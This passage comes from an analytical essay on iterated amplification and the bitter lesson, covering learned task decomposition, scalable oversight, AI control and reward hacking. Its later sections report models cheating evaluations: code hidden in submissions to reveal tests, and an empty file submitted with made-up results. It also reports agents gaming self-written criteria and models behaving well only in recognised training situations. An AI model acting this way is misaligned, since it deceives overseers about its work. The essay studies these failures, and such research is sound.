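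He also writes that the program uses a rollout, a quick simulated game played to the end, to see who wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo did this, but AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's own prediction of the winner. This correction matters more because it shows that AlphaGo Zero's information about what wins comes mainly from self-play games scored by the rules. The search mostly uses the network's estimates, as the composite in amplification uses X's.

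Christiano and colleagues later compared amplification to expert iteration, a general scheme in which a search acts as the expert, a network learns to imitate it, and the improved network strengthens the search. They compare both methods to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones, except that a neural network replaces the stored table.

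The Go results show how much of the benefit of search a network can learn. After training, AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing each move in a single pass without any search, was rated 3,055. That is nearly as high as the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using its own networks, a search and 176 graphics processors. But AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 5,185. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

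AlphaGo Zero complicates the case for amplification because it is also one of the best examples of the bitter lesson. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm plus human games and hand-designed features, lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues warn that learning from experts may "impose a ceiling" on a system. Amplification avoids the simplest form of this problem because X imitates a human with helpers instead of a human alone. But its training target still includes a human, unlike AlphaGo Zero's.

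### How distillation saves computation

The permutation task is a small example of the compute argument. As with s^13, splitting alone saves nothing on s^63(x). Without a trained model, it takes 63 look-ups and H has to act 31 times. Once X has learned chains of 31, it takes two model calls and one look-up. A chain of 127 would double the work without a trained model, but with a model that had learned chains of 63, it would still take two calls and one look-up.

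The saving is larger when each question splits into more parts. With ten subquestions each and six levels below the top, the full tree took 1,111,111 consultations for one question. Suppose X needs 10,000 training questions at each of the six levels where people split questions. Each training question takes ten calls to X, so producing all the training answers takes 600,000 calls, fewer than the full tree needs for one question. X can then answer any number of similar questions with one call each. Adding a seventh level brings the tree to over 11 million consultations and the training to 700,000 calls. The figure of 10,000 is only for illustration, and training X on the answers takes further computation, but each new level multiplies the size of the tree by about ten while only adding to the number of training calls.

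A developer can spend extra computation by, for example, consulting more copies of X for each question, making X larger or generating more training questions. None of these requires much more human labour, because H' takes over from H after a limited number of examples. In the 2018 experiments, X also processed each set of facts, such as the table for s, once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster. Amplification can make better use of a growing compute budget than methods that need an expert to write each new rule.

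But one call to X uses a fixed amount of computation, so X can only match a tree of a million people if a shortcut exists. One exists for s^31, because the permutation has at most 64 positions and a small table could hold every answer. Other tasks may have no shortcut, such as predicting what a long program prints when the only way to find out is to run it step by step. X would make mistakes on such tasks, and H would build the next round on them. The developer could let X work for longer on each question, but would pay for the extra time whenever anyone used the model.

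### Only the training signal has human structure

The methods that lost in Sutton's examples kept human structure in the finished system. A vision program with hand-designed features had to compute them for every image, even if another method would have worked better. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, call amplification's splitting of problems an artifact of training. They distinguish their method from recursive model architectures, where the trained model itself works by dividing a problem.

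The human split therefore has to be efficient enough to run during training, but it doesn't have to compete with other ways of solving the problem afterward. None of the five splitting rules in the 2018 experiments was an efficient direct method, as the 63 look-ups show, but X still learned all five tasks from them.

So step 2 is too strong if it means that amplification forces a model to think in human steps. X can reach an answer in its own way, but training still pushes it toward the answer that the composite gave. Suppose H scores transit designs separately for cost, coverage and risk and adds up the scores, missing that the cheapest design becomes very expensive if the city grows. X may learn to judge a whole design without separate scores, but whenever it marks the cheapest design down for that future expense, training will correct it back toward H's total. X ends up faster than H but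 makes the same mistake.

Speed can still improve answers indirectly. If X gives the old judgment in one call, H can use the time saved to ask about other things, including how each design would cope with growth. X improves this way as long as H, or the model that imitates H, comes up with such questions. The bitter lesson's objection therefore applies even without the split, because people's questions and the way they weigh the replies still set the target.

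### Should safety methods scale with compute?

Jesse Hoogland's 2025 post *The Sweet Lesson* argues that it follows from the bitter lesson that solutions to AI safety need to improve with more computation. One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. A longer and deeper debate should make people more confident that the method rewards honesty. Another is AI control, in which one team plays a model that tries to do harm and another team tries to stop it. Running that game for longer should give a better estimate of how often such a model would succeed.

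Hoogland adds that the procedure's ideal limit must be safe. Theorists would study what a method tends toward with unlimited resources, and experimenters would check whether real training satisfies the assumptions. For amplification by imitation, that limit is HCH, so improvement with more computation is good only if people would want the answers that the unlimited tree gives.

One reader of *The Sweet Lesson* asked what was new, since researchers already called this kind of work "scalable". Another replied that "scalable oversight" means extending human supervision to systems that are more capable than people. A method can do that without reliably turning extra computation into better supervision. For example, a company could hire ever larger panels of specialists to check a model's work. That would extend human supervision for a while, but the cost would rise with the number of specialists,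 and cheaper chips wouldn't help. The second reader added that debate and amplification often do improve with computation, but that researchers tend to leave this as an unstated wish. So calling amplification "scalable" doesn't prove that it meets Hoogland's requirement.

Stephen McAleer reached a similar conclusion from the way companies now train reasoning models. Noam Brown, who has worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, presented McAleer's argument in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. A company might put a model through a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a little training for good behaviour at the end. The model might learn to recognise the situations in that last stage, behave well in them, and carry on as before everywhere else. Small, trusted models that monitor the large one may not be enough either, since a capable model could outsmart them. McAleer therefore wants alignment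 methods that use computation on the same scale as the training that makes the model capable.

Brown partly disagreed. He thought that intensive reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking but doesn't necessarily create fundamentally different ones. He also thought a weaker model might be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than doing the task. If he is right about monitoring, safety methods can fall somewhat behind in compute and still work, so Hoogland's requirement becomes less strict.

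McAleer's main proposal is adversarial training of a grader, a model that judges whether another model has cheated:

1. A generator produces attempts at a task and tries to find the ones that fool the grader most.
2. The grader learns to tell cheating from honest work.
3. The two train against each other until the grader is hard to fool, and the company then uses it to train and monitor other models.

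This would turn computation into better oversight, but only if there is a way to know when the grader has made a mistake. Brown notes that the method relies on a ground truth, an independent way of telling the right verdict, and that the grader may be unreliable without one. McAleer uses "scalable oversight" for methods that work without ground truth, and amplification is one of these. His clearest example of a safety method that scales therefore depends on a ground truth that amplification doesn't have.

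### A game has a winner

Christiano (2019) reposted his 2017 essay on the forum LessWrong, where commenters discussed this difference. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a game of Go ends with a winner even if both players move at random, which keeps the learned moves from drifting away from reality. He later said he hadn't realised that amplification's "tree" was a tree of subtasks, but his point about the winner doesn't depend on that. Another commenter asked whether amplification isn't also grounded, since the human answers unaided at the start. Steiner agreed that the data from the human is grounded, but said the simulated rounds have nothing like the winner of a game. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said this was part of his reason for running the 2018 experiments.

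Those experiments showed that training can be stable without an outside result, at least on toy tasks with correct splitting rules. Suppose instead that the rule is wrong, and in the permutation task H forgets the extra step for odd numbers and computes s^(2k+1)(x) as s^k(s^k(x)). Using the earlier rule, in which 1 goes to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 to 1, the right answer to s^63(1) is 2. H's faulty method applies s only 32 times and gives 5. With more computation, X would learn to give 5 more reliably. Looking up single applications of s wouldn't reveal the error, because each one is correct.

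AlphaGo Zero can recover from a similar mistake. If its network overrates a bad position, the search steers toward that position, and the program starts to lose games from there. Training on the winner, z, then lowers the forecast, and the search stops going there. In the formula for l, this correction comes from the first term, (z − v)². Amplification has a counterpart to the second term, which makes the network match the search, but none to the first. More computation brings X closer to HCH, so X's answers become more accurate only to the extent that HCH's answers are true.

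The difference shrinks when H can check some answers against real-world results, such as how a similar transit system turned out. But where such results are plentiful, a developer can train the model on them directly, so amplification adds less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection to the Go comparison, which was published with Christiano's replies by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought AlphaGo Zero stays aimed at Go because its tree search ends with a precise measure of winning. He imagined a different Go program, a recurrent neural network that feeds its internal state back into itself and chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for more steps. In his example, a naive engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, lets the program run on from there, trains another jump,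 and so on.

By assumption, the original network can't keep getting better by running for longer. The engineer's loop has no outside measure of whether its moves are improving, so it ends up with whatever evaluation the network would have reached anyway. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the system it amplifies can already become very smart in the limit.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces, even if each had only a short time. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed on the method's limit but not on how good it would be. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do well. But he understood that each simulated person might be less able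 than an average person and would work for at most a day, since developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month.

His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus. The people in his example arrive knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their only day. He didn't see how any number of them could invent the method unless they were following rules they didn't understand, like a clerk carrying out a computer program by hand. In that case, the people wouldn't have the knowledge the system relied on, and their good intentions wouldn't influence what it did.

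Christiano can reply that, with distillation, the worker who has only a day doesn't have to learn calculus from the beginning, because she can ask X, which may have absorbed the work of many earlier rounds. But she still has to understand X's replies well enough to combine them and notice when they are wrong. Christiano's answer was to run experiments on simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed. Ought's relay on mathematics problems was close to such a test. Its results favour Yudkowsky, but it didn't use distillation.

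### Whether a rival would gain more

Even if amplification improves steadily with computation, as the defender claims, it also has to improve enough to keep up with rival methods, because step 5 of the argument is about choosing between methods. A commenter called Ofer raised this problem on LessWrong in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment.

Ofer was concerned about distillation because ordinary supervised learning might produce a model with dangerous aims even if it learned from good answers. The developer would therefore have to restrict the learning step to something people could trust. Dai pointed to Christiano's ideas for doing this, such as training on inputs designed to provoke failures, formal verification and tools for seeing inside the model. Ofer doubted that a system restricted in this way could keep up with unrestricted ones.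 Any developer could take the same amplification procedure, replace the safe learning step with the most powerful one available, and probably end up with a stronger system.

Ofer estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build a safe general AI by amplification than to build any general AI as fast as it could, on an annual budget of $10 million. Ofer gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times as long, and 60% for at most a hundred times as long. These were guesses made in 2019 about a narrow version of amplification that used only supervised learning for distillation, and Ofer said there was no strong evidence either way. But Christiano, who invented amplification, had told Yudkowsky that even a method that ran ten times slower would be "almost totally doomed". If Ofer was roughly right, amplification would probably be too slow by that standard.

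Dai found the basic reasoning plausible, because a developer who optimises only for efficiency will probably achieve more of it than one who also optimises for safety. This reasoning applies to constraints in general and gives little indication of how large the difference is. It also differs from the bitter lesson, because the lag that Ofer expected comes from making the learning step safe and would remain even if people split tasks perfectly. A defender of amplification would still have to address that lag after showing that human decomposition scales well.

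Dai wasn't sure how much weight to give his own doubts, since Christiano had thought about the details and was more hopeful. In 2017, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as the best that learned by trial and error. Both thought governments might need to prepare in case safe systems couldn't compete. Dai worried that early research wouldn't settle the matter in time. Slow progress on a safety method may mean that safe and competitive AI is too hard, but it may also mean that the method is wrong, that the researchers aren't good enough, or that they started too early.

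## Can a model learn how to split up tasks, and what is lost if it does?

Iterated amplification never required people to write rules for splitting up tasks. Christiano and colleagues thought that the model being trained, once sophisticated enough, might take over the splitting and help to weigh the answers. Ought called decomposition "another subtask". If a model can learn to split tasks, step 2 of the argument looks weaker, because training can then do without the human knowledge that step 2 criticizes.

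But the human's goals could be lost too. In amplification, whoever splits the questions and combines the answers partly decides what counts as a good answer. A model that takes over the splitting could learn by imitating people's splits, from an overseer's approval of its splits, or from whether its splits lead to correct final answers. Most of the recent systems described below learn from final answers, often after a stage of imitation.

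### Opening and closing threads

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, worked with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 22, 26, 31 and 53 and a target of 27, one solution is (53 − 22) ÷ 31 + 26. A model that searches for a solution in one long text can run out of room first. Pan and colleagues gave their model two operations, spawn and join, for dividing the search:

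1. The model's main line of text, the parent thread, writes a spawn command containing a list of messages. Each message starts a child thread, which is another run of the same model and sees only that message.
2. The children work at the same time. One might start from 53 − 22 = 31, which leaves 31, 31 and 26, and another from 53 − 26 = 27, which leaves 27, 22 and 31.
3. Each child finishes with a join command and chooses what to return. In Countdown, it returns a solution if it found one and nothing otherwise.
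4. The parent carries on with its own earlier text and the returned messages, but without the children's working.

The designers fixed the two operations and wrote a conventional search program to demonstrate them. A small model with 228 million parameters first learned to imitate 500,000 of that program's searches. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, so it could learn when to spawn, how many children to use and what to tell them. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and the average number of children from 6.1 to 8.2. A similar model that searched in a single thread reached 60.0% after reinforcement learning.

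Pan and colleagues then tested what the model had learned by making it use ten child threads, the maximum, both before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 83.2% before and 83.3% after, so the model had learned to use more computation but hardly at all to choose better branches. Sutton would count the greater use of computation as progress. But the result is weak evidence that outcome-based training finds better ways to split tasks than the ones people demonstrate, and it comes from one puzzle and one very small model.

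Later work uses the same scheme, including *ThreadWeaver* (2025), in which child threads can't read one another's work before they join. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes AsyncThink, a Microsoft Research system that starts from a general language model with 4 billion parameters. One copy of the model acts as an organizer. When it writes a sub-query in a "Fork" tag, a worker copy starts on the sub-query while the organizer continues. The organizer requests the result with a "Join" tag. The designers set the tags and the number of copies, and the model learns what sub-queries to write and when.

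AsyncThink also begins with imitation, in this case of examples that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o mostly produced just two patterns: sending out one sub-query at a time, or sending them all out and then collecting all the results. Chi and colleagues therefore put randomly chosen patterns into its instructions, to give the model more to explore from. Reinforcement learning follows, and the reward for a run without format errors is:

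R = R_A + λR_η

R_A measures how correct the answer is. R_η rewards running workers in parallel. It is the average number of active workers divided by the number of copies available, capped at a threshold. If four copies are available and the threshold is 0.5, an average of two active workers earns the full reward and a third adds nothing. Chi and colleagues set this cap because keeping workers busy is usually easier than answering correctly, and the model might otherwise pursue parallelism at the expense of correctness.

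On a harder version of Countdown that asks for four different solutions, AsyncThink found all four 89.0% of the time, against 68.6% for a model that reasoned in one sequence and 70.5% for one that reasoned in two independent sequences. On AIME 2024 problems it only matched the best comparison model, at 38.7%, but with about 28% fewer sequential steps. Without the imitation stage, reward for results didn't lead the model to work in parallel. It sent out sub-queries but had only one copy working at a time, and its accuracy on the harder Countdown fell to 64.8%.

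### Writing a program that does the splitting

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment and at first show the model only the prompt's length and a short extract. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces, call a language model on each piece and combine the results. It writes a new program for each question, whereas OpenAI's book project used one program to cut every novel into passages of the same size.

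Existing models could split up tasks without special training. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on OOLONG, a test that requires a judgment about nearly every line of a long text, and 56.0 when it could write code that called a smaller model. On a variant that requires comparing pairs of lines, the same change raised its score from 0.1 to 58.0, and allowing calls within calls, up to three levels deep, raised it to 76.0. Splitting didn't always help. On questions about computer code, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 when it could write code but not call a model, and 56.0 when it could do both.

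Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split text this way. It learned by imitating 1,000 selected records of a far larger model at work, with no reward for results, and its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. The designers fixed the environment and the calling function, and the model learned how to use them.

Two of the same researchers later compared imitation with reward. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B on eight difficult long-document benchmarks. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 looked at separate examples, proposed a program for splitting the work, and constructed artificial tasks that the program would solve. The researchers then trained Qwen on these tasks in two ways. In one, it imitated about 9,500 records of successful attempts, most of them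 produced with Claude's program as a hint. In the other, it received no hints, only a reward for results.

| Training | Average score | Runs with at least one call to a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 43.2% |
| Reward for results, short practice tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% |
| Reward for results, artificial tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% |
| Imitation of the proposed splits | 58.5 | 97.4% |

Imitation scored higher on average, but each method did better on four of the eight benchmarks. Imitation's three largest leads were between 15 and 22 points, while reward never led by more than about 6. This is the early advantage for built-in knowledge that Sutton describes. Whether it would last is unclear from this comparison, which covers one model and one amount of training. The built-in knowledge was also quite specific, since Claude had seen examples from each benchmark family.

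The effect was different in an older and weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training on results with the short tasks raised its average score from 15.3 to 22.3, but the share of runs in which it called a sub-agent fell from 49.5% to 35.8%, and it relied more on ordinary code. By the bitter lesson's standard this was an improvement, because the system scored better with less splitting. But anyone supervising the model through its subquestions would have had fewer of them to check.

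### Rewarding each sub-agent separately

When a whole team of agents succeeds or fails together, the final result doesn't show which of them did good work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, therefore give each agent a reward of its own. One model fills every position in the tree. Any agent can launch sub-agents by writing them a goal, and the sub-agents can launch others, up to a fixed depth. The reward is:

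reward = success at the agent's own task + λ × (share of its direct sub-agents that succeeded)

If λ is 0.4, an agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 when it completes its task and three of its four sub-agents succeed. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero in two of their three main experiments, because the model already delegated enough to start learning. In a crafting game, a program could check whether each sub-agent had made the item it was asked for. For long documents and web research, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the sub-agents' work.

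In the crafting game, the recursive agents succeeded on 96% of tasks, compared with 73% for a single agent with ample memory. On the hardest tasks, they succeeded on 88%, compared with 20% for the single agent, although training had included only tasks of medium difficulty. In a separate test on medium tasks, agents succeeded 89% of the time when each had its own reward and 79% when all were rewarded for the final result. Rewarding the agents separately relied on a program that could check every part of the task.

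Gandhi and colleagues tried basing the bonus for successful sub-agents on the number that succeeded instead of the share. The model began to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and after about 40 training steps its success on the real tasks dropped sharply. This was reward hacking by decomposition, since each subtask could be clear and each sub-agent could do what it was asked while the split as a whole was useless.

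Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned to direct a "swarm" of agents. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the designers allowed one level of delegation, with sub-agents working in parallel, and applied reinforcement learning only to the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. The sub-agents were an older, fixed version of the model.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, object that rewarding solved subtasks doesn't test whether they were the right subtasks. In their system, SERA, the parent agent writes a list of weighted success criteria for each sub-agent before that sub-agent starts. For example, a sub-agent in a text adventure might have to fetch a key (weight 0.7) and leave the door unlocked (weight 0.3). If it gets full marks for the key and half marks for the door, its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. An unfinished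 subtask scores zero.

The same model writes the criteria, does the work and grades it, so it could raise its scores by writing easy criteria. Lyu and colleagues guard against this by having the model attempt the same subtask several times. An outside program or judge decides which attempts succeeded, and training rewards criteria that rank the successes above the failures. The system also rewards the split itself. A parent earns credit for a delegation only if the whole task succeeds, in proportion to the share of the tree's lowest-level agents that descend from that delegation. If four of eight do, the delegation earns 0.5.

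SERA scored 65.1% on coordination games, compared with 51.9% for Gandhi and colleagues' method. On the crafting game, it scored 74.3%, compared with 68.9%. The reward for the split added 4.8 points on the coordination games and nothing on the crafting game. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and two artificial environments.

### What a subquestion means after training

In amplification, a subquestion is useful for supervision because a person can read it and know what the answer is supposed to be. Ought argues that people can more easily tell what a system's components are doing if the system has less hidden computation and less uninterpretable internal state. A tree of agents that pass short written messages might reduce both, but only if the messages mean what they appear to mean.

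Training on the final result doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a system compares transit designs and learns from how the chosen designs turn out. One agent asks another, "What will this design cost to maintain?" The second agent sometimes gives a high figure for a design that passengers would dislike, the first agent then rejects the design, and the final choice is better. Training would strengthen both habits, and eventually the "maintenance cost" could become a general measure of how bad a design is. Anyone reading the record would see a sensible question and a plausible number, and would wrongly take both to be about maintenance. Ought expects this kind of drift whenever a team tunes a system's components for one overall score. Here the drift is harder to notice because the components communicate in ordinary English.

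How likely this is depends on what earns credit in training:

| System | Credit for the split | Credit for the sub-agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning | Correct final answer | The same final answer |
| AsyncThink | Correct answer, valid format, workers in parallel | The same shared reward |
| Recursive Language Model, rewarded for results | Correct final answer | None |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Success at the parent's own task, sometimes with a bonus | Success at its own subtask |
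| SERA | Success of the whole task, scaled by work covered | Score on the parent's criteria |

AsyncThink and Adaptive Parallel Reasoning tie workers least closely to their instructions. If the organizer asks for solutions that use multiplication and the worker returns one that uses addition, both earn full credit as long as that solution completes the set. Kimi K2.5's workers are frozen and can't adapt to new meanings, so a private code between them and the orchestrator is less likely. The orchestrator could still discover odd phrasings that happen to get useful responses from them. Gandhi and colleagues' separate rewards tie each sub-agent most closely to its instructions, but where a language model is the judge, an agent may learn to satisfy the judge without doing the job.

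Published examples of learned sub-queries are readable. In one example from Chi and colleagues, the organizer has a worker look for combinations based on multiplication while it tries others itself. In another, it tells a worker to assume a convenient edge length for a tetrahedron. But Chi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, and their model had recently been trained to imitate GPT-4o's English. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no imitation stage, mixed languages in its reasoning even though its answers were good. Rewarding correct answers does not directly encourage clear text.

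There is less evidence on whether sub-agents follow their instructions. The best comes from the 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues. In OOLONG, each piece of text has a known label, so they could check the sub-agents' answers one by one. Accuracy was about as high on long, unfamiliar tasks as on the short tasks used in training. This is reassuring, but the case is favourable because the model could already do the subtask, labelling short pieces of text, and the training changed only how the top-level agent worked.

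SERA's criteria could give an overseer something more to check, since the parent commits to them in plain language before the work starts. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model could still game criteria it writes for itself. When they added a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, without checking whether high scores went to successful attempts, success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. The criteria stayed useful only while they were tied to verified results, and an overseer without such results would have to judge each list of criteria on its merits.

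### Three ways to train the splitter

Ought gives the example of a system that answers questions by searching the web, where writing search queries is a simple way to split up the task. A developer could train the model to copy queries that people write, have a person rate each proposed query before anyone sees its results, or reward queries that lead to highly rated final answers. Ought describes WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, as using the last method.

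Training a model to imitate how people split up tasks keeps more of amplification's purpose than the other options do. The 2018 system did this with H', a stand-in for the human, and the limit is still HCH. The disadvantage, as the bitter lesson predicts, is that more computation makes the imitation more accurate but leaves the splits only about as good as people's.

None of the newer systems tests this directly, because their models imitated a search program or another language model. If Claude Opus 5.5 proposes the splits, for example, they reflect what Claude learned in training, and human judgment is at best a distant influence. Imitation did teach skills that instructions didn't. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, their trained model had to solve four tasks in a row. Telling it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered its success rate on all four from 55.2% to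 47.2%. Training it on examples of handing work over raised the rate to 77.5%.

Training a model on approval gives it more freedom than training it to imitate. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the human-and-copies composite and train X to maximise it, instead of having X copy the composite's answers. X could likewise propose ways to split a question, and the composite would judge whether the parts cover what matters and whether their answers would settle the question. People can often recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of, so a model that searches through many possible splits could go beyond human ideas. It would lose only the splits that work for reasons the overseer can't see. People who trust the bitter lesson here and people who don't disagree mainly about how many such splits there are.

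The overseer has to approve a split before seeing its results, because waiting to see whether the split worked would make this outcome-based training again. Even with early approval, a model that trains hard against an overseer's judgment may learn to propose splits that only look thorough, much as the models in the crafting game learned to pile up easy subtasks for the bonus. Early approval also takes a great many judgments. On the coordination games, Gandhi and colleagues' method called its outside judge about 148,000 times to train one small model, and SERA called it about 36,000 times. Those calls judged finished subtasks, not proposed splits, but people probably couldn't approve splits themselves at that scale. A learned judge would have to do it for them, and the result would depend on how reliable its judgments remained as the model trained against them.

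Training on the final outcome keeps all of the bitter lesson's advantage. The model can find any way of splitting the task that works, or stop splitting if that works better, and extra computation goes into improving the result. But the subquestions are no longer guaranteed to mean anything to a person. This training also needs a final answer that someone can check, and amplification is meant for tasks that lack one. Countdown, the crafting game and the document benchmarks all have answers that a program or a judge can score. Lyu and colleagues leave tasks whose overall result nobody can verify exactly for future work.

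A developer might get around this by training a splitter on checkable tasks and then using it on the others. Some learned splitting transfers. After training only on Countdown, AsyncThink solved 89.4% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 65.7% for a model that reasoned in one sequence and 84.2% for one that combined independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to rank documents by writing style could also rank mathematical problems by similarity. The same plan worked in both of their domains, and only the content differed. Transfer was weak when the plans differed. Training on the short practice tasks added only 2.4 points to Qwen3.8-27B's average on the harder benchmarks.

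Unlike these tasks, splitting up a question about a transit plan also involves deciding whether to ask about disabled passengers at all, and how much the answer should count against a lower fare. A model could learn from puzzles how many subquestions to ask and when to stop, but a puzzle's answer key wouldn't correct it for leaving those passengers out.

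## Does the bitter lesson apply to oversight, or only to capability?

Defenders of amplification can make a second reply to the bitter lesson, which is that it applies only to tasks where success can be scored. In all of Sutton's cases, researchers agreed on what counted as success and argued about how to achieve it, so his lesson is about how best to raise a score. Amplification is meant for tasks that have no score to raise, such as writing a transit plan, which has no answer key as a puzzle does. The history of computer chess is a poor guide to those tasks. Defenders who make this reply are denying step 3 of the argument, the premise that end-to-end training can do the same tasks.

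### A lesson about raising scores

Sutton claims that a general method with enough computation will score higher than one that relies on human knowledge. In chess, the score is the same as the real value of the work, because players want to win. In speech recognition the two are very close, since a system that matches a careful transcript has got the words right. Where they differ, one would still expect the general method to score higher, but the real value of its work could fall, because a method that is better at finding high scores is also better at finding ways to score highly that nobody wanted.

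Christiano and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2018 paper when they sorted tasks by whether a program, a person or neither can supply the training signal. All four of Sutton's fields belong in the first two groups. For those groups, they agree with him that an outside measure of quality would make human decomposition unnecessary.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do, is one way someone who trusts the bitter lesson might hope to supply the missing score with computation. Christiano and colleagues saw two problems with this. On tasks beyond human ability, the system would have to work out what people would prefer if they could think better than they do. Nobody ever observes the right answer to that, so different accounts of people's goals can fit the same behaviour. A planner who always picks the cheapest design may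 care only about money, or may be unable to forecast how many people will ride. Her choices fit both accounts, and more computation wouldn't show which is right.

Amplification avoids the problem by defining the goal through the way people combine answers. This determines whose judgment counts but doesn't ensure that it is good.

### What models do to a flawed score

The gap between S and V is already large enough to spoil measurements. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that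 gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it thinks the model is not far beyond its rivals. Software is one of the easiest fields to check automatically, yet the estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on which successes METR counted as legitimate. METR warns that the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a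 result.

Cheating should get worse on harder tasks. Suppose one in 100 of a model's programs is correct, and one in 500 passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them. Among 1,000 programs, about ten are correct and two are cheats, so a sixth of the rewards go to cheating. On a harder problem, where only one program in 10,000 is correct but the flaw is just as easy to exploit, 10,000 programs include about one correct solution and 20 cheats, so over 95% of the rewards go to cheating. Generating more programs doesn't change these proportions, and training on the rewards makes them worse, because it teaches the model to write whatever kind of program passed.

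These figures are invented, but the pattern matches what researchers find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models from different companies and found that most cheated at a steadily higher rate as tasks got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects company figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

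All of this evidence describes finished models, so it doesn't show that outcome-based training made them cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides better evidence on that. It gave 13 models multi-step office and programming tasks with tempting shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly by imitating examples after its initial training, took a shortcut 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned by reinforcement on final answers, did so 13.9% of the time. In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with made-up results.

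Thaman's comparison is not a clean experiment, because the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training. It also used only 40 separate tasks per model, plus some longer chains. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked small models as they were trained on automatically checked rewards, and found that cheating began when real performance levelled off or fell. On a harder set of programming problems, 14% of the worst model's apparently successful solutions were cheats.

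Learning to cheat can also change a model's other behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack their rewards while training on coding tasks. As Thaman summarises it, such a model could go on to deceive people, take actions resembling sabotage, and pretend to share its trainers' aims. This happened only under some conditions, and certain countermeasures reduced it. The study matters for the reply because a bad score may make the model less safe on tasks unrelated to the score, as well as reducing quality.

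Some evidence is more encouraging for outcome-based training. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden tests, and found that the gap was smaller for more capable models, though it never closed. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating fell from one Anthropic reasoning model to the next. But the problems in *EvilGenie* stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may still cheat on harder problems. Consistent with this, Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

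### Tasks that people judge badly

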